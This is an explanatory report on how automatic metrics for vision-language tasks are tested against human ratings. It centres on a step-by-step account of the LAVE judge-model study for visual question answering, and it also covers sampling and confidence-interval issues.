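# Testing automatic metrics for vision-language systems against human judgement

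## What is being tested, and why a metric needs the test

Vision-language systems are computer programs that handle pictures and words together, some by turning a picture into text and others by turning text into a picture. Researchers compare them by scoring their output on a fixed set of test items. That output runs to thousands of answers, captions or images, so a program called a metric usually does the scoring. Each output it scores is called a prediction. A metric's score is useful only if people who looked at the same prediction would mostly agree with the score. Researchers can't tell this from the metric's formula, so they have to collect human verdicts on a sample of predictions and compare them with the scores.

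### Three tasks

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a question about it and answers in ordinary language. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) gave the task its usual open-ended form, with questions such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" When people answered the questions about photographs, 89% of their answers were a single word.

In captioning, the system describes an image without being asked a question. Captions used to be one sentence of about ten words, but current systems write a paragraph, and their errors are subtler. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows two descriptions of a photograph of a dog and a kitten. A model wrote that the kitten was standing on its hind legs and reaching for the stick in the dog's mouth, while a person wrote that the kitten was leaping at the dog's face. The human caption won because it got the kitten's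 posture right.

Text-to-image generation reverses the task, so the prediction is an image. A user types a prompt, such as "A red cat" in *Naïve PAINE* (2026), and the system draws it. Many different images would satisfy the prompt equally well.

### Why people are the standard, and why they cannot do the job every time

The quality of a caption cannot be measured independently of the people who read it. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls human evaluation the gold standard, but adds that it is expensive and that repeating it will not give exactly the same results.

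Human judgement is slow and expensive to collect. For *CapArena*, graduate students made 6,522 choices between two captions at an average of 142 seconds each, or about 257 hours of work to rank 14 systems and a human baseline. The automatic version that Cheng and colleagues built afterwards costs $4 per system tested. Expert labour is slower still. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), 15 specialists wrote and checked questions about AI-generated images, each handling at most 30 images a day to limit fatigue, at a total cost of about $15,000. For some uses, human judgement isn't an option at all. Developers often monitor image quality to decide when to stop training a model, as *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) points out, and they can't convene a panel for every check.

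In *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues call automatic evaluation a surrogate for human evaluation. Their review of 314 captioning papers found that human evaluation has declined in recent years.

### Four families of metric

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, sort caption metrics into four families, and Lan and colleagues use nearly the same division for text, images and speech. The four families work for all three tasks in this report.

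The oldest family of metrics counts the words that a prediction shares with references, which are answers or captions that people wrote in advance. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, computes what share of the prediction's word sequences also occur in the references. METEOR gives more weight to how much of the reference appears in the prediction, and it accepts stems and synonyms as matches. CIDEr gives distinctive phrases more weight than common ones, while SPICE converts each caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relations before comparing them. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) note in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* that none of these metrics takes the image as input, so a true detail that no reference mentions gets no credit. This can be a severe handicap, as Berger and colleagues show with an image whose valid captions have no content words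 in common. They counted 71 caption metrics in the literature and found that the great majority of papers use only these four and ROUGE, another overlap metric, although all five correlate weakly with human ratings.

Embedding metrics are meant to compare meaning instead of wording. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or an image. The network is trained so that inputs with similar meanings get similar numbers. Closeness is usually measured by treating two lists as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. BERTScore compares the words of a prediction with those of a reference this way. CLIPScore compares a caption with the image itself, using a network called CLIP that embeds images and texts in the same space. It therefore needs no reference, and it can also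 score a generated image against its prompt. However, a wrong answer can be close in meaning to the right one. Agrawal and colleagues decided against using word embeddings to score answers because "left" and "right" have similar embeddings. On generated images, *Align Beyond Prompts* (2025) found that CLIPScore had the lowest correlation with human judgement of all the metrics it compared.

A third family of metrics learns directly from human judgements. Developers collect images and texts with people's ratings or preferences, train a network to predict those judgements, and then use it to score new outputs. Polos, DENEB and Pearl are metrics of this kind for captions, and ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are for generated images. In *Align Beyond Prompts*, the scores from these last three matched human judgements better than CLIPScore's did.

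Judge models, finally, are general-purpose language or vision-language models that receive a written instruction to rate a prediction. Zhang and colleagues asked theirs to rate a caption from 0 ("does not describe the image at all") to 9. They did not use the digit the model printed. They took the probability *p*(*d*) that the model assigned to each digit *d* and computed the expected rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

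score = (1/9) × Σ *d*·*p*(*d*) / Σ *p*(*d*)

A judge model that puts half its probability on a score of 7 and half on 8 yields 7.5/9, or 0.83. Averaging avoids the many ties that whole digits would produce. In a ranking of 33 metrics, judges of this kind, with references included in the instruction, came first on the three most recent caption test sets. One caption in that study mentioned two women where the photograph showed a woman and a man. The embedding and trained metrics scored it near the top, whereas the judge scored it low, as people had. But judges also underrated some correct captions that the other metrics scored much as people did.

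No family of metrics is best in every case. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), an earlier work with the same main title as the expert study above, correlated metrics with human scores on several kinds of text-to-image prompt, and the best metric changed from one kind to the next. A good result on one kind of prediction is therefore a poor guide to how a metric will do on another, so the test has to be repeated for each kind.

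### VQA Accuracy

The standard metric for visual question answering belongs to the overlap family and is simple enough to work by hand. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to every question, each from a different person. If *n* of those people gave exactly the answer that the system gave, then

accuracy = min(*n*/3, 1)

A model's answer earns full marks if it matches three or more of the human answers. Before comparing them, the evaluation program standardizes the model's answer and the human answers. VQA's *Results Format Overview* lists the steps, which include changing capitals to lower case, turning number words into digits, and deleting articles and most punctuation.

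There is a complication, which the original paper puts in a footnote. Agrawal and colleagues also wanted to score people on the same scale, and a person's answer has only nine other answers to match. To keep the comparison fair, the program scores a system's answer against every possible set of nine references and averages the ten results. Of those ten sets, *n* leave out one of the matching answers and the other 10 − *n* keep them all, so the final score is

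(*n*/10) × min((*n* − 1)/3, 1) + ((10 − *n*)/10) × min(*n*/3, 1)

With one match, the first term is zero and the second is 0.9 × 1/3, so the score is 0.3. Two matches give 0.6, three give 0.9, and four or more give 1.

*The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) discusses a photograph with the question "How is the veggies being cut?" Four people wrote "diced", two "cubed", two "squares" and one "with knife". A system that answers "diced" scores 1. "Cubed" scores 0.6, though it means nearly the same, and "with knife", which answers a different reading of the question, scores 0.3. Any answer that nobody wrote scores 0, however good it is.

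Under this rule, people score only 83.3% on photographs, partly because exact matching treats "happy" and "joyful" as different answers. A program that always replies "yes" scores 70.8% on yes/no questions, although only 58.8% of people's answers to them were "yes". The scoring ceiling helps explain this gap, since an answer given by four people out of ten earns the same full score as one given by all ten. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) still uses the same average over reduced sets of references to score its systems.

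### The data behind a test

Every test of a metric can be written as a table with one row per prediction. The table below continues the vegetable example. The first three metric scores are real. The last two predictions are made up and match no reference, and all the human ratings (1 for accept, 0 for reject) are also made up.

| Prediction | Metric score (VQA Accuracy) | Ratings from five people | Pooled label |
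|---|---|---|---|
| diced | 1.0 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| cubed | 0.6 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| with knife | 0.3 | 1 0 1 0 0 | 0.5 |
| into little cubes | 0 | 1 1 1 0 1 | 1 |
| grated | 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

The last column combines several ratings into a single value, using the rule from *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023), which introduced a judge model called LAVE. An answer scores 1 if at least four of five raters accept it, 0.5 if two or three do, and 0 otherwise. Other studies use different rules, such as *T2I-ReasonBench* (2025), which takes the mean of three people's scores for each generated image.

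We then measure agreement by comparing the second column with the fourth. Here the metric does well on "diced" and "grated" and badly on "into little cubes". The third column is still worth keeping because pooling loses information. A 0.5 can stand for a three-to-two split, and a 1 can hide a dissenting rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined judge models on two text tasks, summarising code and writing notes on code changes, and found that comparing them with pooled labels alone often makes them appear to match or surpass human raters when the humans disagree with each other.

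The raters in such a table judge whether a prediction is acceptable, meaning that a person who sees the image and the question or prompt would let it pass as a correct response. Studies differ in the standard they give raters. Mañas and colleagues showed people the image and the question but no references. *MemEye* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember what they have seen, had one annotator accept or reject each answer according to whether it conveyed the same information as a single reference. The annotator and the judge model disagreed on only two of 71 answers, both to a question about a route, which the reference described by how things looked along the way and the system described by landmarks. Directions by landmark might take a walker to the right place and still not convey the same information as the reference. What makes a caption acceptable also depends on its purpose. Berger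 and colleagues point out that a caption for someone who cannot see the image has to replace it, while a newspaper caption adds to it.

People also use metrics to judge single predictions, such as whether an answer is correct or which of two captions is better, and to rank systems, which depends only on averages over many predictions. A metric that does one well may not do the other well. In the *CapArena* data, METEOR matched people's choices between two captions slightly more often than a newer metric, VDC-Score, but its ranking of the systems was further from the human one. Averaging tends to cancel random errors, but not errors like METEOR's, which favoured some systems over others.

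### Several valid answers, several defensible verdicts

Two difficulties recur when testing metrics against human judgement, and they are easy to confuse because both show up as disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues mention both. One question about colour may have several correct answers, such as "white", "tan" and "off-white". People may also disagree about which answer is correct, some saying "yes" and others "no".

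In the colour case, several predictions are right. Mañas and colleagues give another example, an image with the question "What are the sticks for?", to which "balance", "pushing" and "skating" are all reasonable replies. Five raters could unanimously accept each reply. The human data would then be clear, and any error would come from a metric that gives credit only to replies in its list of references. More references would help, and so would a metric that also gives credit to new answers that are as good as the listed ones.

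The other difficulty is that careful people can reach opposite verdicts on the same prediction, each with good reason. *TIFA* (2023), which checks generated images by asking questions about them, told raters to answer "no" to "is there a man?" when a human figure might or might not be a man. This rule makes the data consistent but doesn't resolve the ambiguity, and a rule to answer "yes" would have been equally sensible. More references don't help here either. Sometimes people disagree about emphasis. When Cheng and colleagues had a second person judge 400 caption comparisons, the two raters agreed on 78%, and the researchers attributed the rest to differing views of which parts of the image mattered, not to mistakes. *MemEye* had one borderline answer among its 72 and left it out of the count.

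VQA Accuracy treats the two situations alike. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that in more than 13% of the yes/no questions about photographs, more than three of the ten people answered "yes" and more than three answered "no". The formula above gives both answers full marks, as it would for "white" and "off-white". That is arguably fair when a figure may or may not be a man, but if four people misread the question, a wrong answer gets full marks. The score can't distinguish these cases because the number of matches is the same.

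## A complete test, step by step: answers to questions about images

In 2023 Mañas and colleagues set out to show that a judge model could match human scoring of answers to questions about images more closely than VQA Accuracy does. They called their metric LAVE, for LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation (an LLM is a large language model). Their study is a good one to follow step by step because they began with the old metric's errors, collected human ratings on a large scale, and held back part of the data when designing the new metric.

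VQA Accuracy worked reasonably well while researchers trained and tested each system on the same dataset, because the system learned that dataset's phrasing. By 2023 they were often testing systems on datasets the systems had not been trained on. Such a system may answer "sunny" where the references have "clear", or "table" where they have "on table", and exact matching gives it no credit. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) had people judge such answers and found that a system's accuracy could rise by as much as 33.5 percentage points. Some developers had started to reshape their systems' answers to look more like the references. Mañas and colleagues objected that the metric was what needed fixing.

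### Answers that people accepted and VQA Accuracy did not

To find out what a better metric would have to fix, Mañas and colleagues read 400 answers that VQA Accuracy had scored below 0.5 but at least four of five raters had accepted. With ten references, a score below 0.5 means that at most one person had written the same answer. The researchers took 100 answers from each of four combinations of system and dataset and sorted them by the cause of the low score. They based their categories on a list that Luo and colleagues made in 2021, when proposing to add alternative answers to the references.

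| Cause | Share of the 400 | Answers that fail to match each other |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 34.25% | "What are the sticks for?": balance / pushing / skating |
| Too much or too little detail | 27.75% | "What color are the flowers?": pink / pink and orange and red |
| Synonyms or near-synonyms | 21% | "What is the setting of this picture?": field / plains / grassland |
| Broad or bad question, or a vague answer | 18% | "How many sheep are there?": many |
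| Raters were wrong | 8.25% | |
| Same stem, or different formatting | 5.75% | "What shape is the building?": rectangular / rectangle |
| Broader or narrower term | 5% | "What is in the blender?": vegetables / carrots |
| System answered "unknown" | 3.75% | |
| Question fits several objects | 2% | "What kind of sign is this?": billboard / street sign |

The shares add up to 125.75%, so some answers must have had more than one cause. Only a minority of the failures are differences in wording that a dictionary or a word-stemming program could fix. "Balance" and "skating", for example, have different meanings, so comparing meanings won't match them. Many "where" questions also have several valid answers, because a person can describe where a clock is by its position in the picture or by the objects next to it.

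The fifth row covers the 33 of 400 cases in which Mañas and colleagues thought that the raters were wrong and the low score was right. Human ratings are the standard in a test like this, but they contain errors, so a perfect metric would disagree with some of them.

All 400 answers were cases in which exact matching had been too strict, so we need the full set of rated answers to see how often it is too generous. In that set, people gave full marks to 3,601 answers (16.33% of the total) that VQA Accuracy scored below 0.5. They gave zero to 379 answers (1.72%) that it scored above 0.5. The old metric was therefore rarely wrong when it gave an answer a good score, which matters for the results.

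### Nine sets of answers, five raters for each answer

Mañas and colleagues wanted different kinds of answers, so they combined several systems with several datasets. Two recent systems, BLIP-2 and PromptCap, answered without any training on those datasets. The researchers also used two versions of an older system, BLIP, one fine-tuned on the dataset VQAv2 and the other on VG-QA. Each BLIP version answered questions only from datasets other than the one it was fine-tuned on.

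The datasets differ in ways that affect a metric. VQAv2 has ten reference answers for each question, while VG-QA has one, and OK-VQA includes questions that require outside knowledge. Not every system answered questions from every dataset. After removing low-quality data, the study had 2,450 answers from each of nine pairs of system and dataset, or 22,050 in all (which the paper rounds to 22.1k).

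The raters were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They had to live in the United States or Canada and have more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. They earned 15 cents for ten questions, or 20 cents for OK-VQA, where they sometimes had to look up a fact. At those rates, the total pay for rating all nine sets is roughly $1,900.

Each rater saw an image, a question and one answer, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. Mañas and colleagues took this rating screen from *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*. Under its instructions, a correct answer had to be accurate and address the question directly. One worked example was the reply "at zoo" to "Is this at a museum?". Raters were to reject it even though the scene was a zoo, because the right answer was "no".

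Five people rated every answer, and their ratings were combined into a single label of 1, 0.5 or 0 using the same rule as for the vegetable answers. The 2022 study had used a stricter rule, which counted an answer as correct only if at least four raters accepted it. In that study's data, raters split three to two, in one direction or the other, on 32% of questions. The stricter rule marked all of those answers incorrect, whereas a label of 0.5 records that the raters disagreed.

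Mañas and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 62 for agreement between the raters, on a scale where 100 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is fairly low for such a simple task. To see why, the researchers looked at ten of the most divided cases. One was the answer "2" to "How many ceiling lights are there?", for an image that shows two lights directly and a third only as a reflection. Another was "white" for a clock with only small patches of white. The researchers thought some raters had been too lenient, but in other cases it was hard to say whether the answer deserved credit. The alpha of 62 reflects both problems without separating them.

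The researchers also collected ratings for 4,000 further answers that BLIP-2 and BLIP gave to questions from VQAv2 and VG-QA, and used only these when designing the metric. Five of the nine test sets contain PromptCap answers, OK-VQA questions or both, so they show whether the metric works on a system or dataset that was not used to design it.

### How LAVE scores an answer

LAVE gives a language model a three-part text prompt and no image. The first part is an instruction in which Mañas and colleagues ask the model to rate the answer's accuracy, given the references, on a scale where 1 means incorrect or irrelevant, 2 ambiguous or incomplete, and 3 correct. The model must give its reasons before the rating. They end the instruction with a sentence that begins "THIS IS VERY IMPORTANT", under which any answer other than "yes" or "no" to a yes/no question is incorrect.

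Eight worked examples follow the instruction, each with a question, references, an answer, a reason and a rating. Mañas and colleagues wrote one set of eight for yes/no questions and another for all other questions. In one example, the question is how many people are in a picture, the references are "four", "three" and "two", and the answer "a few" gets a 2 because it is less specific. In another, the answer "fruit" gets a 1 for the question "What type of fruit is in the picture?" In a third, the references all describe people as sitting, and the answer describes them as "resting". It gets a 2 because people who sit are often, but not always, resting.

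The last part is the case to be scored. For the question "Which window is slightly open?", the references included "right" (twice), "right one", "right window", "one in back", "second one" and, oddly, "yes" (twice). The system had answered "the right window". The language model wrote that this was correct and finished with a rating of 3. A small program then reads the final digit *r* and converts it to a score:

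*s* = (*r* − 1)/2

The possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, the same values as the pooled human labels. VQA Accuracy removes "the" from the same answer, which then matches only one reference and scores about 0.3.

Before putting the references into the prompt, LAVE removes any that occur less than a quarter as often as the most common one. With ten references, this rule can only remove an answer that a single person wrote, and only if at least five others agreed on a different one. The rule is meant to remove mistakes such as the stray "yes", but because it depends only on counts, it probably also removes a few unusual answers that are correct.

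The raters looked at the image and had no references, while the judge model had only the references and assessed whether an answer was compatible with them. The two approaches usually lead to the same verdict, because the people who wrote the references had seen the image. The verdicts can differ when an answer is true of the image but nothing in the references suggests it. To find out how often this happens, Mañas and colleagues checked whether they could judge the answers in 100 examples from the references alone. They needed the image in 12 cases, and in 11 more it was helpful but not necessary.

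They ran LAVE with three language models: the freely downloadable Flan-T5-XXL and Vicuna-13B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. They developed the prompt on Flan-T5 and used it unchanged with the other two, which if anything puts those two at a disadvantage. They also tried averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, much as Zhang and colleagues later did for captions, but found no improvement.

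### Turning scores into a measure of agreement

Every answer now had a metric score and a pooled human label. Mañas and colleagues compared the two using Spearman's rank correlation. This method ranks the answers once by metric score and once by human label, gives tied answers the average of their ranks, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

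As a small example, VQA Accuracy scored the five answers about cut vegetables 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0, and their human labels were 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0. Counting up from the worst, the metric's ranks are 5, 4, 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and the human ranks are 4, 4, 2, 4 and 1. Spearman's coefficient is 0.52. It falls short of 1 mostly because the metric gave 0 to "into little cubes", which people accepted. If the metric had given that answer full marks, the coefficient would have been 0.92.

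The LAVE paper multiplies these coefficients by 100, so the vegetable example would appear in it as 52.

### Which parts of the prompt mattered

Mañas and colleagues changed one part of the prompt at a time and recomputed the correlation on the 4,000 development answers, with Flan-T5 as the judge. Two of the four development sets show the pattern well because one has ten references per question and the other has one.

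| Version of the prompt | BLIP-2 on VQAv2 (ten references) | BLIP-2 on VG-QA (one reference) | Overall, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 67.5 | 61.6 | 66.7 |
| One worked example | 55.4 | 61.0 | 59.1 |
| Four worked examples | 68.9 | 60.3 | 65.4 |
| No reasons before the rating | 58.7 | 63.9 | 65.6 |
| Rare references kept | 62.5 | 61.6 | 64.9 |
| Image caption added | 68.5 | 63.5 | 66.9 |

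Going from one worked example to four made a large difference, and going from four to eight made a small one. Dropping the request for reasons lowered the result by only about one point overall, but by almost nine points where there are ten references. Where there is only one reference, it raised the result by more than two points. Mañas and colleagues suggest that ten references often conflict, so the model benefits from working through them before rating, whereas it can easily compare an answer with a single reference directly. Dropping rare references also helped only with VQAv2, as expected, because a single reference can't be rare and so is never dropped.

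The version that gave the judge model a caption describing the image scored highest overall, by 0.2. The researchers still left the caption out, because the captions in this experiment were written by humans and came with the datasets. For new images, a LAVE user would also need a captioning system, which would add cost and introduce its own errors.

### The results

The table gives the Spearman correlations on the nine test sets for LAVE with GPT-3.5 and three of the six metrics that Mañas and colleagues compared it with. Soft VQA Accuracy is a variant of VQA Accuracy that gives partial credit based on how many letters must change to turn the answer into a reference. An asterisk marks the test sets with a system or dataset that the designers had not used.

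| System and dataset | VQA Accuracy | Soft VQA Accuracy | BERTScore | LAVE (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, VQAv2 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 50.6 | 74.3 |
| BLIP-2, VG-QA | 41.2 | 49.9 | 11.7 | 60.2 |
| BLIP-2, OK-VQA* | 48.7 | 47.7 | 38.6 | 61.5 |
| PromptCap, VQAv2* | 65.8 | 67.1 | 41.1 | 72.0 |
| PromptCap, OK-VQA* | 48.2 | 53.5 | 42.7 | 57.4 |
| BLIP (VG-QA version), VQAv2 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 72.1 | 83.6 |
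| BLIP (VG-QA version), OK-VQA* | 70.4 | 66.8 | 59.4 | 70.0 |
| BLIP (VQAv2 version), VG-QA | 41.9 | 52.0 | 15.9 | 58.5 |
| BLIP (VQAv2 version), OK-VQA* | 68.8 | 67.9 | 60.5 | 67.6 |
| Overall | 60.1 | 63.9 | 31.5 | 68.9 |

Overall, LAVE with GPT-3.5 is almost nine points ahead of VQA Accuracy. Its lead over the best older metrics, Soft VQA Accuracy and CIDEr, is smaller, since both scored 63.9. The LAVE versions that ran on freely available models were barely ahead of those two, scoring 65.0 with Flan-T5 and 64.1 with Vicuna. Soft VQA Accuracy compares answers by counting character changes, so it can treat a wrong number as nearly correct, because "3" and "8" differ by only one character.

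The size of these gaps also depends on the statistic. Mañas and colleagues repeated the comparison with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of answers that the metric and the people put in the same order. LAVE with GPT-3.5 still came first, with 65.3. Soft VQA Accuracy, which gives partial credit for matching letters, lost its lead over plain VQA Accuracy, scoring 54.6 against 55.8.

LAVE's advantage over exact matching was largest on VG-QA, at 17 to 19 points. With just one reference answer, exact matching rejects nearly every good answer that is worded differently. A judge model can often recognize such answers as equivalent to the reference.

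BERTScore did worst by far, even though it is meant to recognize similar meanings. Mañas and colleagues point out that it compares texts word by word and was designed for whole sentences. The answers here are very short. *Towards Flexible Evaluation for Generative Visual Question Answering* (2024), which introduced another human-rated dataset for testing VQA metrics, reports that about 97.9% of the answers in VQAv2 have fewer than three words.

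BERTScore's overall figure is 31.5, but the average of its nine separate correlations is 43.6. For VQA Accuracy, the two figures are almost the same. The overall figures probably come from ranking all 22,050 answers together. BERTScore takes the best match among the available references, so answers to questions with ten references tend to score higher than equally good answers to questions with one. This lowers its correlation in a single ranking. BERTScore is last by either figure.

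### Why exact matching did well on BLIP's answers

BLIP is an exception to the general pattern, since plain VQA Accuracy correlated with human judgement slightly better than LAVE with GPT-3.5 did in three of its four sets. Mañas and colleagues write that LAVE beats all the older metrics on the systems and datasets they held out when designing it. Their table supports this for BLIP-2 and PromptCap, but not for BLIP on OK-VQA, where CIDEr was also ahead of LAVE with GPT-3.5.

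They attribute this to BLIP giving more wrong answers. The average human score was 0.76 for BLIP-2 and PromptCap and 0.53 for BLIP. Exact matching almost never credits a wrong answer, but the judge models sometimes did. GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as a reply to "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" as a reply to "What does this device generally do?"

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that every verdict is either accept or reject. A strict metric accepts 75% of the acceptable answers and none of the unacceptable ones. A lenient metric accepts 95% of the acceptable answers, but also 30% of the unacceptable ones. If 75% of a system's answers are acceptable, the strict metric's correlation with human verdicts is 0.65 and the lenient metric's is 0.69. If only 53% are acceptable, the correlations become 0.76 and 0.68. The ranking reverses even though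 neither metric has changed, because the correlation depends partly on how many of the system's answers are acceptable.

LAVE did much better than exact matching on the fourth BLIP set, which used VG-QA. BLIP's answers may have been worse than those of the newer systems there too, but VG-QA has only one reference answer per question, so exact matching rejects many good answers. Those errors outweigh the benefit of rarely accepting bad ones.

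VQA Accuracy also held up on yes/no questions, which made up 12.6% of the test. It reached 91.4 on them, against 88.4 for LAVE with GPT-3.5 and 78.3 for LAVE with Flan-T5. On all other questions, LAVE with GPT-3.5 did better, with 65.7 against 56.6 for VQA Accuracy. A judge model can add little when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and the references can confuse it, because 38% of the yes/no questions had both words among their reference answers. The judge models also tended to accept replies such as "tile" to "Is the floor made of wood?", which raters rejected. The prompt's special rule for yes/no questions was meant to stop this but helped only slightly, and only with GPT-3.5.

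### Back to the 400 failures

Mañas and colleagues then used LAVE to score the 400 answers from the start of the study. The scores were much higher than with VQA Accuracy, particularly for synonyms and for answers with more words than the references. For a question about which country's flag an image showed, the references were "usa" and "united states of america", and the system answered "american". Exact matching gave this answer 0, and LAVE gave it 1. Scores improved less for broad questions and for questions with several valid answers, which together account for about half of the failures. On those, Flan-T5 generally did better than GPT-3.5.

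This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because people had accepted all 400 answers and a metric that accepted everything would have scored perfectly. The comparison shows that LAVE is less strict than exact matching. Only the full test, which includes wrong answers, shows that most of the extra answers LAVE accepts are correct.

LAVE's explanations let a person check why an answer got its rating. In one example, the reference answers for a plane were variations on "red, white and blue", and the system answered "white and red". The raters and LAVE both gave this answer 1. LAVE's explanation was that the references mention both colours, though a stricter reader might have objected that blue is missing. Mañas and colleagues also found that the language model occasionally made false statements in its explanations, especially when the references contradicted one another.

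On OK-VQA, VQA Accuracy and LAVE ranked the systems in the same order, though LAVE gave BLIP-2 and PromptCap closer scores. LAVE is also slow, because the language model has to write an explanation for every answer it rates, so Mañas and colleagues recommend VQA Accuracy for everyday development and LAVE for final comparisons.

The LAVE figures are out of date because they describe language models from 2023 and earlier. Newer tests use Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.86 for GPT-5.4 and 0.00 for exact matching on 250 answers. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.92 for a text-only judge on 570 answers that the official metrics had rejected. Agreement isn't always so close. *CUS-QA* (2025) found correlations of only about 0.6 to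 0.8 for judge models. Judges can also still be too lenient. In *MemLens* (2026), a rule-based check found that the judge accepted wrong answers on 5.4% of items and rejected right ones on 1.0%.

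## Choosing the predictions and the question put to raters

A metric's measured agreement with human judgement depends on which predictions researchers ask people to rate and what question they ask about each one. Changing either choice can raise or lower the agreement figure, and sometimes reverses the order of two metrics.

### Which predictions to rate

LAVE lost its lead on most of BLIP's answers, apparently because more of them were wrong, so a test needs predictions from weak systems as well as strong ones. Oi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) planned for this when they built MMHE, a dataset of human ratings described in *Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models*. They drew 100 items for each of four tasks: answering questions about photographs, answering questions about documents, captioning, and describing one object so that a reader can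 pick it out. Ten models, from InstructBLIP to the much stronger GPT-4o, produced the outputs, with three models used for each item. Even so, most of the texts received the top score for fluency, and ratings that vary so little can't show whether a metric distinguishes fluent text from clumsy text.

A metric's measured agreement with raters also depends on how researchers select the predictions. ReXVal, which Yu and colleagues published in 2023, is the usual dataset for testing metrics that score AI-written reports on chest X-rays. Six radiologists counted the errors in 200 reports, four for each of 50 X-ray examinations. These are real reports about other patients, not AI-written ones, and each was chosen because one of four metrics scored it highly against the correct report. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, measured agreement separately for the 50 reports that each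 metric had selected. Kendall's tau for BLEU was 0.52 on the reports BLEU had selected and 0.13 on those selected by RadGraph, a metric that compares the medical terms in two reports and the relations between them. For CheXbert, which compares diagnostic labels, tau ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. Chance explains part of this spread, since each group is small, but a single figure for either metric would hide how much agreement varies with the selection.

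Reports written by AI systems contain other kinds of mistakes. According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, the RadGraph score was the best single metric in early comparisons with radiologists. *RadEval* (2025) then compared metrics with radiologists' assessments of reports by three AI systems. When all the reports were pooled, RadGraph showed no significant correlation with the number of serious errors, and CheXbert gave higher scores to reports with more of them. A metric that did well on older systems, or on substitutes for them, needs to be tested again on current ones.

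The predictions should also be new to the metric's designers. Baharoon and colleagues wrote 30 difficult test cases, called RadJudge, many of which illustrate the principles behind CRIMSON, their own metric. One principle is that a hardened aorta matters more in a patient of 25 than in one of 75. CRIMSON passed all 30 cases, and the runner-up, a judge model called GREEN, passed ten. On ReXVal, which a different team had annotated years earlier, the two metrics performed about equally, with tau between 0.61 and 0.71 for CRIMSON and between 0.62 and 0.70 for GREEN. RadJudge provides good evidence that CRIMSON does what its designers intended, but little evidence of how much better it is on ordinary reports.

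An ordinary sample may contain no outright failures, so researchers sometimes have to add them. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) used several metrics to score an empty report, with no findings, and compared its score with that of a report by the AI system MAIRA-2. The empty report scored higher in 1.0% to 90.7% of cases, depending on the metric, even though the metrics had agreed with radiologists about equally well on ReXVal. ReXVal contains only real reports, so it couldn't have exposed this flaw.

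Borderline cases also have to be sampled deliberately, because a random sample may include only a few. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, tested models on vague questions that Korean internet users had posted with a photograph. To check their judge model, they divided its range of scores into five equal bands and drew 50 responses from each. This guarantees a mix of bad, middling and good responses, but the researchers choose the proportions, and these affect overall agreement. Suppose a metric matches people on 98% of clear cases and 70% of borderline ones. Overall agreement is 95% if one case in ten is borderline, but 84% if half are. Researchers who sample this way should report agreement for each band separately, and weight the bands by their natural frequency if they want an overall figure.

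### What a small sample can show

*MemEye* provides a good example of a small, careful test of a judge model. The team collected 72 answers by taking three questions from each of 12 categories and two systems' answers to each question. They shuffled the answers and hid the systems' names. Excluding one borderline answer, a human rater and the judge agreed on 69 of 71 answers (97.2%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94.

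To see how far such a figure could be off, we can compute a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that it contains the true value in about 95% of samples. The textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 93.3% to 101.0% here, which is impossible. Wilson's formula works better for small samples and for shares close to 0 or 1:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

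With *p* = 69/71, *n* = 71 and *z* = 1.96, the terms before the ± sign add up to 0.999, the term after it is 0.047, and the divisor is 1.054. The interval therefore runs from 0.952/1.054 to 1.046/1.054, or about 90% to 99%. The judge might disagree with this rater on anywhere from about one answer in ten to fewer than one in a hundred.

Even this interval is somewhat too narrow, because the formula assumes that the answers are independent. They came in pairs, two to a question, and both disagreements were about the same question. If we count questions instead of answers, 35 of 36 had no disagreement, and the interval widens to between 86% and 99.5%. Counting the dropped borderline case as a disagreement would lower the agreement rate to 69 of 72 answers, or 95.8%. Neither interval accounts for the choice of rater. With only one rater, we can't tell whether a second person would have judged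 the answers differently.

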